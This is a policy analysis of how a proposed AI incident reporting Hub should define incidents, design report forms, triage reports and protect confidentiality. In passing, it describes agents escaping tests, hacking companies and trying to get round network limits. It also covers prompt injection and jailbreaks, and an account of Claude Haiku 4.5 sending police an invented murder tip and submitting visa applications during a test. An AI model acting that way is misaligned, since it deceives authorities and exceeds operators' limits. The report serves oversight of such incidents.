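### Control incidents, jailbreaks and cybersecurity incidents

Under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an agent's uninstructed actions are a control incident only if they are significant and compromise the limits that its operator set on the task or the operator's means of overseeing it. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it. The agencies have not yet settled how to score severity, so "significant" is still a matter of judgement. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident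 but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The federal agencies' terms differ from the OECD's. If an agent escapes from its test environment and does no damage, the agencies would call it an incident and the OECD would call it a hazard. A federal near miss is a step further from harm, such as when an agent finds a way out but a monitor stops it. A combined count of "near misses" from both kinds of records would therefore mix different types of events.

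In a control incident, nobody told the system to misbehave. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so they exclude cases such as prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that an agent reads, and backdoors deliberately built into a model. Hoefer excludes jailbreaks for the same reason, because the user is trying to make the system misbehave. The distinction is useful to engineers because keeping out hostile instructions is a different job from containing an agent that has received none. But it can be hard to draw at first. If an agent read hundreds of web pages before doing something strange, one of them may have contained a planted command, and the developer may need weeks to find out.

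Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or information without lawful authority, or that violates the law, security rules or acceptable use policies. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery outside its task may cause a control incident without any cyberattack.

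A jailbreak may well be a cybersecurity incident, since the user has probably broken the provider's acceptable use policy. McGregor similarly counts it as a security incident when a user gets a company's hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve.

### Incidents as weakened claims

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a different test, for a mandatory system limited to extreme threats. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a type of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose unacceptable risks. After release, any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident.

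A broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", would rest on narrower ones. One might be that the model cannot help a technical person without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. If the developer then discovered that the model was coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, which the developer had claimed it could not meaningfully do, the developer would have to report this whether or not the attack succeeded.

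Ortega objects that the OECD's phrase "could plausibly" gives a company no procedure to follow. A developer might learn that someone will use its model to amplify a flood of internet traffic aimed at a water treatment plant. Its incident team may have nobody on call who knows whether that could plausibly endanger the public. With a safety case, the developer would have thought through much of this in advance. Ortega points to nuclear power, where the criteria are specific and include early warnings. In 2024 a US operator had to report that a plant's secondary containment had been out of operation for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

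This test's weakness is that developers write the claims. Ortega admits that they would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the government could review each case and insist on broad claims. That would keep developers from claiming too little but bring back some of the vagueness, because staff would again have to judge which risks are "unacceptable". Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. The same event could count as an incident for one company but not for another that had already admitted its model could do such things.

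The biggest problem for a voluntary Hub is that most reporters, such as a rejected tenant or a hacked company, would never have seen the safety case and so could not apply the test. The test would suit developers reporting on their own released models, as an addition to the OECD definitions.

### CBRN: capabilities found in testing

Most CBRN reports would probably concern a capability that a developer found in testing, which the Hub would accept as a hazard. Completed attacks are rare, and the government would usually learn of one from the police or hospitals before it heard from an AI company.

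NIST's own working definitions are narrower. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of incident: attacks that compromise an AI system's security, and "AI-induced incidents", in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm. One of their examples is someone using a model to help create a bioweapon. A tester's finding that a model could give such help would fit neither category, because no harm has occurred yet.

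It is harder to decide how much capability is enough to report. A model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a library already offers. Comparing novices with and without the model, as in Ortega's example, is a better measure because it shows what difference the model makes. But models keep improving, and Ortega notes that OpenAI's rating of the CBRN risk from its leading models rose from low to medium during 2024. If each new model exceeds the same threshold, the Hub will learn very little from the fifth report of this. It would learn more from results that surprised the developer, or from cases in which a safeguard failed and a user reached the dangerous capability.

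Some threats fall outside this area even though they involve AI. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal may be dangerous, but the AI system has not made the harm more likely. That is a matter for the police, and the Hub would learn little about AI from it.

### When discrimination is illegal

US law forbids discrimination on certain grounds, such as race, in certain settings, such as housing and employment. Intentional discrimination is the clearer case, but a policy can also have a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on a protected group even if nobody intended it to. An unequal result alone does not make the policy illegal. In a housing case, the plaintiff must show that the policy caused the disparity, and the defendant can answer that the policy serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory policy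 would meet the same need.

The tenant-screening company in Robusto's memo was SafeRent Solutions, which gave landlords a score for each applicant. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants, says the score ignored housing vouchers, although public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The tenants also objected to the use of credit histories, because Black and Hispanic applicants have lower median credit scores. Christine Webber, one of their lawyers, said in an article republished by the firm that the data an algorithm uses could have "the same effect as if you told it to discriminate intentionally".

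SafeRent replied that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision (Fortune, 2024). The Justice Department supported the tenants on this point, and the judge refused to dismiss those claims. The OECD definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so the Hub would count such a case as an incident even though a landlord made the final decision.

The company settled for $2.275 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), landlords requesting a score must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a housing voucher. The court gave final approval in November 2024 without deciding whether the score was illegal, so this example remains an allegation. The Hub would have to accept allegations to receive reports of such cases while they were still going on.

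The order from the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) covers an income-based class of voucher holders and a race-based class of Black and Hispanic voucher holders. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which helped represent the tenants, described the claim over harm to voucher holders as one under Massachusetts law. Federal housing law does not list voucher use as a protected characteristic, so the same refusal to rent could be illegal in Massachusetts but legal in a state that does not protect voucher holders.

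In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation to the extent that it covers disparate impact, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The Department of Transportation later made the same change to its own rules.

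None of this repealed a statute, so tenants can still sue under state laws like the one in Massachusetts and under the federal Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. But they have probably lost the kind of federal support that the SafeRent tenants received. The change matters especially for algorithms, because a model can produce a discriminatory result even if nobody who built it intended one.

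If the Hub accepted only reports of discrimination that federal agencies were willing to pursue, it would exclude most of this category, and its scope would change with each administration. It would do better to record the unequal result and the system that produced it, and let courts and enforcement agencies decide whether the law was broken.

### Attacks on AI, using AI and by AI

Existing cybersecurity practice mostly fits incidents in which an AI system is the target. Raunak and Cihon's examples include stealing a model, poisoning its training data and compromising a supplier. Their working definition, from CISA's playbook, covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, and the information stored on them.

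Attacks using AI are harder to classify because the AI system may be working normally. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million financial scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that the working definition covers attacks on AI systems but not the use of AI to deceive people, for example by writing more convincing phishing messages. The victim of such an attack often can't tell whether AI was involved. The AI company may be able to, because it can see the attacker's account. A report from the company that a foreign government had spread a hacking operation over several accounts would therefore be more useful than a large number of suspicious emails from the victims. The Hub could not sensibly ask for reports of every attack that uses AI, because nearly all attacks may soon use it.

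In an attack by AI, an agent breaks into a system without anyone directing it to. Fischer and Presta describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a test, run by an outside laboratory, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. They note that the main US law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult to show when no person chose the target. The Hub might receive two different reports of one such attack, because the developer would report a control incident and the hacked organisation would report an ordinary intrusion.

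The summer's escapes may already have influenced NIST's categories. In May, its staff spoke of misuse and malfunction. By November, NIST's description of the same workshop also included "unintended actions".

### Broad or narrow scope

Croxton and colleagues wanted a broad scope so that agencies would have as much data as possible and NIST could build its categories from real cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued for precise definitions in a May 2026 issue brief. It warned that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the results hard to compare.

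The Forum's information-sharing agreement has a narrow scope. Six companies share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models, and "capabilities of concern" such as help with CBRN weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover discrimination. According to the brief, the first year led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no examples.

Companies that may have to file reports have an interest in narrow definitions. Their argument is still good for mandatory reporting, where vague wording creates uncertain legal duties. It is weaker when applied to a voluntary Hub, because a company that is unsure can decide not to report. The Forum itself says that voluntary information sharing is generally better suited to near misses and early warnings, which would make up much of what the Hub collected.

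The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, recommends broad definitions. It also recommends the split between mandatory and voluntary reports that Caroline Jeanmarie of the same organisation supports. The experts disagreed about how broad the definitions should be, and some wanted to include job losses from rapid automation. The OECD's "harm to communities" might cover those losses, but labour statistics would measure them much better than incident reports.

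Noise would still be a real burden on the Hub's staff. McGregor warned that cases of misuse are "approaching an infinity", because people can misuse AI to do almost anything. Overlap would also be a problem, since by McGregor's rough count more than 100 organisations already handle related material, from vulnerability databases to child safety groups. Croxton and colleagues acknowledged that the Hub would duplicate some voluntary cybersecurity reporting. McGregor proposes having many databases that share their data, with each specifying the types of incident it covers.

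On balance, the Hub should accept a broad range of reports and, as NASA does, handle the volume by fully analysing only a selection. Reporters should not have to decide whether something was a hazard, a control incident or a jailbreak before reporting it, especially when the answer depends on an investigation. Staff can apply the labels later and should record which definition they used.

The table applies four definitions to six invented cases. The last column assumes that the developer's safety case contains a relevant claim, and follows Ortega in covering only publicly released models.

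| Case | OECD definitions | Federal control definitions | Federal cybersecurity definition | Safety-case test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester gets usable help with a biological weapon from an unreleased model | Hazard | Neither, because the tester asked for it | No | No, because the model is unreleased |
| A screening score rejects Black and Hispanic voucher holders disproportionately | Incident, if it violates their rights | Neither | No | No, because the test covers only national security |
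| Thieves copy a released model from its developer's servers | Incident, as harm to property | Neither | Yes | Yes, if the case relied on keeping the model secure |
| A criminal jailbreaks a released model and uses its help to shut down a hospital's computers | Incident | Neither, because the criminal gave the instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent running an unreleased model leaves a test and breaks into another company's servers | Incident if it causes harm, otherwise a hazard | Control incident | Yes | No, because the model is unreleased |
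| An agent running a released model tries to get around its network limits unprompted, and a filter stops it | Hazard | Near miss | Possibly, as an imminent threat to security policy | Yes, if the case said the agent would respect its limits |

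## The report form and what happens after it arrives

If Hub staff decide whether an event was a hazard, a control incident or a jailbreak, reporters only have to supply the facts. Croxton and colleagues wanted the form to require as little information as possible while letting reporters add as much as they wished. They expected this to make companies worry less about leaking sensitive details and to make reporting easier.

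Each required field will put some people off. A rejected tenant can't name the version of a screening model, and a company's lawyers may want to check every answer. But each blank makes a report less useful. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found only six fields in common: an ID, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country or industry, and the AIAAIC Repository had none for the people harmed. They found it hard to tell how severe an incident was in either collection. Anyone who merged the two would struggle to tell whether serious incidents in hospitals were becoming more common.

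It is harder to show how many reports a required field deters. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) argues that simple categories encourage people to report. This is surely right, but a designer would want to know whether a tenth field deters 1% of reporters or 30%. The Hub could find out by giving different reporters different versions of the form.

### Where the existing formats disagree

Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, designed their list of fields for mandatory reporting. In a voluntary system every field would be optional, and members of the public would get a shorter list covering the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

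The OECD's reporting format is meant for anyone in any country. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, one of them a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four systems and added 19 they considered essential. Seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional.

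The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is for companies with a legal duty to report. The Commission opened it to public comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In November, it published a separate template for the most capable general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

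*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches and found broad agreement on the main types of harm, but much less on dates, technical detail and causes.

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission (high-risk draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end | Start, end, detection, and when the company realised it had to report |
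| Technical detail | Name and version, training data, autonomy, links with other AI systems (all optional) | Published documentation for the system, model and data | Registration, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions |
| Causes | Compulsory choice from a list, with room to explain | Technical and other factors, recorded separately | Likely cause in open text, with root causes left to the final report |

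The most useful date missing from the OECD's list is the date of detection. The gap between an event and its detection shows how long a company's monitoring missed it, which other developers would want to know. The Commission's draft has a field for detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't define an incident's end date. If an employer replaces a biased hiring model in March, the fault ends then, but the people the model rejected may still be out of work in June. Sidhu and colleagues also want reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that readers don't later mistake a guess for a fact.

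The Commission's fields for technical detail look like those of a form for physical products. A chatbot has no serial number, and its developer may change the underlying model without changing the name. CSET's documents contain much more technical detail, but they describe a model in general, so they would be the same for every incident involving it. For an AI agent, investigators would probably learn most from the tools it could use and the actions it could take without approval. The OECD's fields on autonomy and on links between AI systems come closest to recording this.

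The disagreement over causes is partly about timing. The Commission expects a company to investigate and then report again, so it needs little at first. The OECD asks for a cause immediately, and one of the choices on its list is "overreliance and intentional misuse". That choice would apply both to a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis and to a criminal who makes a deepfake, although a separate optional field covers wrongful use. The Hub memos call for deliberate misuse to be recorded separately, so the Hub could not copy the OECD's list unchanged. Open text is an alternative, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows, which NIST could not compel.

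Sidhu and colleagues trace the differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A report could explain an incident, identify one that deserves investigation, or add evidence of a pattern. The Hub would need reports for all three purposes, but one form would not have to serve them all at once.

### A short form and a fuller one

The two forms below combine the memos' rule with features of the published formats, but neither memo contains them. Everyone who files a report would complete the short form, and staff would send the longer one only for reports they chose to study.

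| Field on the short form | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| What happened, or what could happen | Staff can do nothing without it |
| Has it harmed anyone? | Separates incidents from hazards without making the reporter learn the terms |
| Is it still going on? | Lets staff find urgent reports first |
| Which AI system, or which company was using it? | Shows staff whom to contact, and helps them match reports |
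| When did it happen? (known, estimated or unknown) | Helps staff match reports and put events in order |
| Did someone misuse the system deliberately? | Misuse and malfunction usually need different remedies |

Reporters would have to answer every question, but could answer "don't know" to all except the first. Choosing "don't know" takes a few seconds, and staff would know that the reporter had not overlooked the question. Contact details, the reporter's role and supporting files would be optional.

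The short form leaves out several of the OECD's compulsory fields. Staff are better placed to judge severity, because a company has a reason to understate it and a victim may have nothing to compare it with. Supporting material matters, but an employee may have no safe way to copy any. A compulsory email address would rule out anonymous reports. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose also requires too much for a public form. Its 17 required entries, including the reporter's surname and the model's version, would be reasonable for a developer but would exclude most of the public.

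Excluding people outside the developer would leave out many incidents that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The follow-up form would go mainly to companies and researchers, who could still decline to answer any part of it:

- **Dates of the start, the detection, the end of the fault and the end of the harm.** These show how long the problem went unnoticed and whether fixing the system also helped the people affected.
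- **Model version, tools and permissions.** Other companies with a similar setup could check their own.
- **Safeguards that failed, and any that worked.** Dixon and Frase argue that near misses can reveal what prevented the harm, which is often more useful than another account of what went wrong.
- **Suspected causes, with the evidence for each.** Prompts about data, the model, the way people used it and the company's own procedures would help reporters who don't know where to start.
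- **Number of people affected, and whether anyone can undo the harm.** Staff need both to judge severity.
- **Steps to reproduce the problem, unless they are dangerous.** A failure that staff can repeat is much easier to verify.
- **Other organisations already told.** The Commission's draft has this field, and it would help staff recognise two accounts of the same event.
- **Changes made since, and whether they worked.** Other developers could copy a successful fix or avoid a failed one.

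The Hub could also borrow the Commission draft's closing statement that submitting the report is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident. The wording would let an engineer report early without seeming to admit fault, though it would not stop anyone from suing.

### From acknowledgement to closure

The memos don't set out a procedure for handling reports. The sequence here draws on NASA's practice in aviation and on proposals by Sidhu and colleagues.

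The software can acknowledge a report automatically by recording when it arrived and issuing a number. Sidhu and colleagues would use this number to link the first report with later ones, and an anonymous reporter could use it to check back for questions. The receipt should appear on the screen, because an email to a work account might identify an employee as the reporter. Failing to tell people what happened to their report is probably more common than failing to acknowledge it, and it leaves them little reason to send another.

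The Hub would then store the report securely. Its security officer would decide which staff can open each report, and would keep the sender's identity apart from the account of the event. (How the law could protect that identity and keep the file from public records requests is a separate problem.) A breach would be worse than a breach of most government databases, because the Hub would hold a list of weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed.

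An analyst then screens the report, deciding whether it concerns AI and how soon somebody needs to act. NASA allows five working days for this step. That is too slow when an agent is still active on someone else's network, so staff would have to look within hours at any incident marked as ongoing. Screening fails when reports arrive faster than people can read them, as happened to NIST with reports of software flaws.

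Deliberate flooding would make this much worse, because a language model can write thousands of plausible reports, each slightly different. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) notes that anonymity lets one person create many false identities to undermine a network. It also discusses ways to confirm that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing that person's identity. The Hub could use a similar check to give verified reporters a faster queue, while still reading a sample of the other reports. It should not reject automated reports altogether, since Chan and colleagues also want agents to be able to report incidents involving other agents.

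Software could group near-identical reports, but it might hide a real one among the fakes. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that filters for companies' own monitoring alerts never hide severe categories or new types of anomaly. The same rule would suit the Hub. It would let some junk through, but only in the categories where missing a real report would be worst.

Heavy reporting by a few people isn't necessarily an attack. Agarwal and Nene found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's incidents by May 2024. These contributors were filling a gap, but their interests would still have influenced what the database contained.

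Next, an analyst decides which reports are duplicates. Software can suggest matches from the date, system and place. The analyst could overlook a second victim by merging reports of separate events, or mistake one event for a trend by leaving duplicates unmerged. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. The Hub could avoid choosing by keeping a record for each event and linking the records to a shared fault. If one screening model wrongly rejects 400 tenants, staff would see that 400 people were affected and that one model was responsible.

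Verifying a report takes an analyst who knows the subject, such as housing law or network security. The analyst would look at logs and try to reproduce the problem, and would ask the developer for its account unless that would expose an employee who had reported it. NASA does not verify the reports it receives, and the Hub wouldn't need to verify every report that only adds to a pattern. But a company could invent an incident to damage a competitor, so staff should not pass on an accusation as fact. A label such as "unverified" or "supported by logs" would let them keep a report without endorsing it. Verification will often fail because the company declines to help or has already deleted the logs.

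Two analysts would then rate severity independently and compare their ratings, and a senior colleague would settle any disagreements. The OECD's scale runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. If staff used it as a ranking, a minor injury would rank above a model that could help cause an epidemic but hasn't. Staff should therefore rate actual and potential harm separately. CSET's factors would help with both ratings, because they include how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted, whether it is reversible and whether people could have opted out.

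Staff use the rating to decide which reporters to call back first, although they may already have had to call a reporter to verify the report. As in aviation, the analyst has to phone before the Hub deletes the contact details. Calling back doesn't work if the reporter was anonymous, or if the company's lawyer takes the call when only its engineer could answer the questions.

A senior duty officer should decide whether to send an urgent alert, and must be able to send one at any stage, even before verification is complete. The alert would go first to whoever can fix the problem. A false alarm might lead a hospital to switch off a useful system, and a public alert about a real flaw could reach attackers before the fix reaches users. Sending the alert to only a few people, and stating how certain the staff are, reduces both risks.

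The analyst decides when to close a case and records the reason in writing. The analyst would tell the reporter the result and pass the record on for coding into categories. Under Ortega's proposed mandatory system, the government agency would also help change a company's safety and security procedures after an incident. The Hub could only suggest changes. If a company stops replying, staff may be tempted to close the case as resolved, so the record should distinguish "fixed" from "no further information" and allow staff to reopen it.

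### Reports about CBRN threats

If someone used an ordinary web form to report in full how a model helped with a weapon, copies of that account would end up on servers, in backups and in inboxes, and perhaps in any AI tool that staff used for screening. Such reports need a separate channel, and neither memo describes one.

A reporter who ticks a box on the short form would submit a brief notice instead of a description. The notice would include a contact, the broad category (such as biological or chemical), whether the model is public, whether anyone outside the company has received the dangerous output, and whether the problem is continuing. The form would include an instruction to leave out prompts, outputs and technical steps. These details would be enough to set priorities, since a public model already giving dangerous output to strangers is more urgent than an unreleased one on an isolated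 computer.

An officer with a security clearance would then reply and arrange a secure channel or a meeting. That officer would decide who needed the details and, if NIST had no specialists with the right clearance, would send the details to specialists at another agency. Ordinary Hub staff would see only the notice and, later, a summary of which safeguards had failed. An attack already under way is a matter for the emergency services and the police.

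A notice might be too vague for staff to see that it is urgent, so the officer should reply to every notice, even those that look minor. Some reporters will ignore the warning and paste everything into the public form. Staff would need a way to isolate that text, move it to the secure system and delete the other copies without emailing it to each other for advice. The path also assumes that the reporter can use a secure channel. A large developer probably can, but an independent researcher may not have clearance or know whom to trust, and would need a named person to call.

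### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its Claude models took on live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes one test in which the task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police said the tip was flagged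 as spam and nobody investigated it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August. The table applies the known-or-estimated rule to both cases. The September estimates are based on The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which reported that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip.

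| | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | May and August 2026 (known) | 18 July 2026 (known) |
| Detection | Between August and early October (estimated) | By mid or late September (estimated) |
| Notification of the agency affected | By October (estimated) | Mid or late September (estimated) |
| Public disclosure | October 2026 (known) | 9 October 2026 (known) |

Anthropic could have completed the short form within minutes of finding the tip. It would have reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip during a test on 18 July, and that nobody had misused the model. It would have answered "don't know" on harm until the police confirmed that no detective had followed up the tip. The hardest question would have been whether the problem was still going on, because similar tests might have been running. Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all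 its internal evaluations.

The police could not have filed a useful report in July. They had an odd message in a spam folder and probably no way to tell that an AI model had written it. Only the developer's logs linked the message to the model. If the police and Anthropic had both reported the tip in September, staff could have matched their reports using the form's field for other organisations already informed.

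Staff would also have to decide how many incidents to record. The tip and the visa applications affected different agencies, so they should have separate records, but staff should link them because both came from tests on live websites. The 19 applications in August could share a record if the same fault caused them, with the one in May kept separate as the first sign of trouble.

The tip and the visa applications did little harm but could have done much more. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a murder case or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The visa applications could have taken up officials' time if the department had processed them. Both would probably be hazards under the OECD's definitions. The most useful entry on the follow-up form would be the delay in detection.

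If Anthropic had noticed the May application at the time and reported it, the Hub could have warned every developer testing agents on live websites, two months before the false tip. A different report form would not have helped, because Anthropic had not noticed the application.

The Hub might also receive reports like this tip. Its form would be a public web page that accepts plausible text from strangers, much like the one in Philadelphia, so an agent in a badly controlled test could use it to report an incident that never happened. A spam filter worked for the police, but the Hub would have to filter reports more cautiously, because some genuine ones would come from strangers with very odd stories about AI.

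## Keeping reports confidential

A developer that reports a dangerous flaw to the Hub may want to keep three things secret: that it sent the report, what the report contains, and that anyone sent a report at all. The harm from revealing each one depends on who learns it.

| | The public | People suing the company | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported | Journalists and customers ask the company what went wrong | Lawyers learn whom to sue | Rivals bring it up with the company's customers |
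| What the report says | Attackers may copy the method | It may prove what the company knew, and when | Rivals learn about the model's design or unfixed weaknesses |
| That a report exists | People speculate and file records requests | Lawyers know which document to demand | Rivals start looking for the company with the flaw |

FOIA determines what the public can obtain, court rules determine what litigants can obtain, and the Hub's own access rules would determine what competitors see. Croxton and colleagues would let a contributor reveal its identity only to Hub staff. The staff would have to keep it confidential, but a judge could still order its disclosure.

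### Guessing the company

Suppose five companies develop the most capable models, and the Hub publishes a report from one of them without its name. A reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing the company. Each of the other four companies knows it didn't send the report, so its chance is one in four. If the report mentions that anyone can download the model, and only two of the five companies allow that, an outside reader's chance rises to one in two. The month of the model's release might then identify the company. Three yes-or-no details are always enough to identify one company in five if each splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, and a single unusual detail can be enough.

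The real odds are usually worse, because the candidates aren't equally likely. If one company runs half of all tests on AI agents, readers will suspect it first. A report that doesn't name the company also puts all five under suspicion, which gives the four innocent ones a reason to deny involvement. If all four do, readers can identify the fifth.

Aviation has a much larger pool of possible reporters. NASA receives so many reports that an account of a pilot misreading a taxiway sign could describe thousands of people. Some of the Hub's reports could also describe many people, at least before details are added. If a tenth of 6,000 hospitals used the same AI scribe, a report that named the product would leave 600 candidates. Naming an average-sized state as well would leave about 12, and adding that it was a children's hospital could leave one. The Hub could safely publish the product or the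 state, but perhaps not both.

Some readers could also identify a report's source from their own records. The State Department, for example, could recognise an account of Anthropic's visa applications no matter what the Hub removed from it. Fellow contributors are a harder problem, because under the memos' proposal the Hub would send redacted reports to other developers. Developers know the most about each other's models, so they are the readers most likely to work out whose model a report describes.

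Staff could make a company harder to identify by giving a quarter instead of a date, or by publishing a single account once several companies have reported the same fault. This works well for some lessons. For example, developers can act on a warning that agents may submit a real form when a practice copy fails to load, without knowing which model did it. But a flaw in an unusual design is hard to explain without describing the design. The Hub could then show the company the redacted version before sending it out and warn that rivals may still guess whose it is. Because of this risk, the Hub shouldn't promise companies more than that it won't name them.

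### Public records requests

Of FOIA's nine exemptions, Exemption 4 is the main one for a company's report. It covers trade secrets, as well as confidential or privileged commercial or financial information supplied by someone outside the federal government. Courts define trade secrets narrowly, requiring a direct link between the information and the process of making a product. A training method might qualify, but an account of what the finished model did to someone probably would not. Most incident reports would therefore have to qualify as confidential commercial information to be exempt under Exemption 4.

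The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators of US nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It gathered candid accounts from plant employees and circulated safety reports among its members. It also voluntarily gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC refused.

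At the time, courts treated business information as confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain, or substantially harm the company's competitive position. A trial judge twice ruled for the NRC, but appeal panels twice found the evidence of harm inadequate. The full D.C. Circuit then changed the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), holding that information given voluntarily is confidential if its provider would not customarily release it to the public. The reports met the new test. The vote was seven to four, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

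INPO's arrangement was very similar to the proposed Hub. Companies in the same industry pooled accounts of their own failures and let a federal agency read them on certain conditions. Circulating the reports to the whole industry did not make them public. NIST would have a somewhat easier case, since the NRC could have compelled companies to hand over such information and NIST could not. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented and objected that courts would no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

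The Supreme Court changed the law in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, and the department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. The Court dropped the requirement to show competitive harm and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

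The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* advises agencies to consider it anyway. An agency can give the assurance directly to the company, or publish it on the agency's website or in a regulation. A history of protecting similar records can also imply an assurance, but a new Hub would have no such history, so NIST should put the assurance in writing.

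The reporting form needs careful wording, because NIST could lose the exemption if it added a standard government privacy notice below its own promise of confidentiality. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 describes a 2021 case in which an agency had notified people that it might disclose their information for routine purposes to other agencies and to outside bodies such as the media. The court read the notice as a refusal to promise confidentiality. In another case that year, the court treated a loan form's reference to FOIA and the Privacy Act as a warning that disclosure was possible.

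This is awkward for a Hub that plans to share reports, but a 1993 Supreme Court decision about FBI sources helps a little. The Court held that people can speak in confidence even if they know that a limited number of others will hear what they said, as long as they don't expect it to be published indiscriminately. The Department of Justice recommends the case as a guide to implied assurances of confidentiality under Exemption 4. The Hub's form should therefore name the agencies and types of contributor that could see a report, and state that none of them may publish it.

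### Is an incident report commercial?

Showing that an incident report is commercial may be harder. The D.C. Circuit accepted that INPO's safety reports were commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of the plants' owners. But in 2023 the same court held that the information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of disclosing it are not enough.

Trial courts have interpreted "commercial" narrowly, which should worry AI developers. According to the Department of Justice's guide, one court held in 1998 that records of medical emergencies on commercial flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in the air. Another ruled in 2021 that information about Volkswagen's compliance programme did not qualify, because the agency had not shown that it was intertwined with matters such as sales or profits.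 Nor is information commercial just because releasing it would damage a company's reputation. A developer's account of its safeguards and testing methods would probably count as commercial, but a plain account of a chatbot encouraging a user's delusion might not, because it seems closer to the records of medical emergencies on flights.

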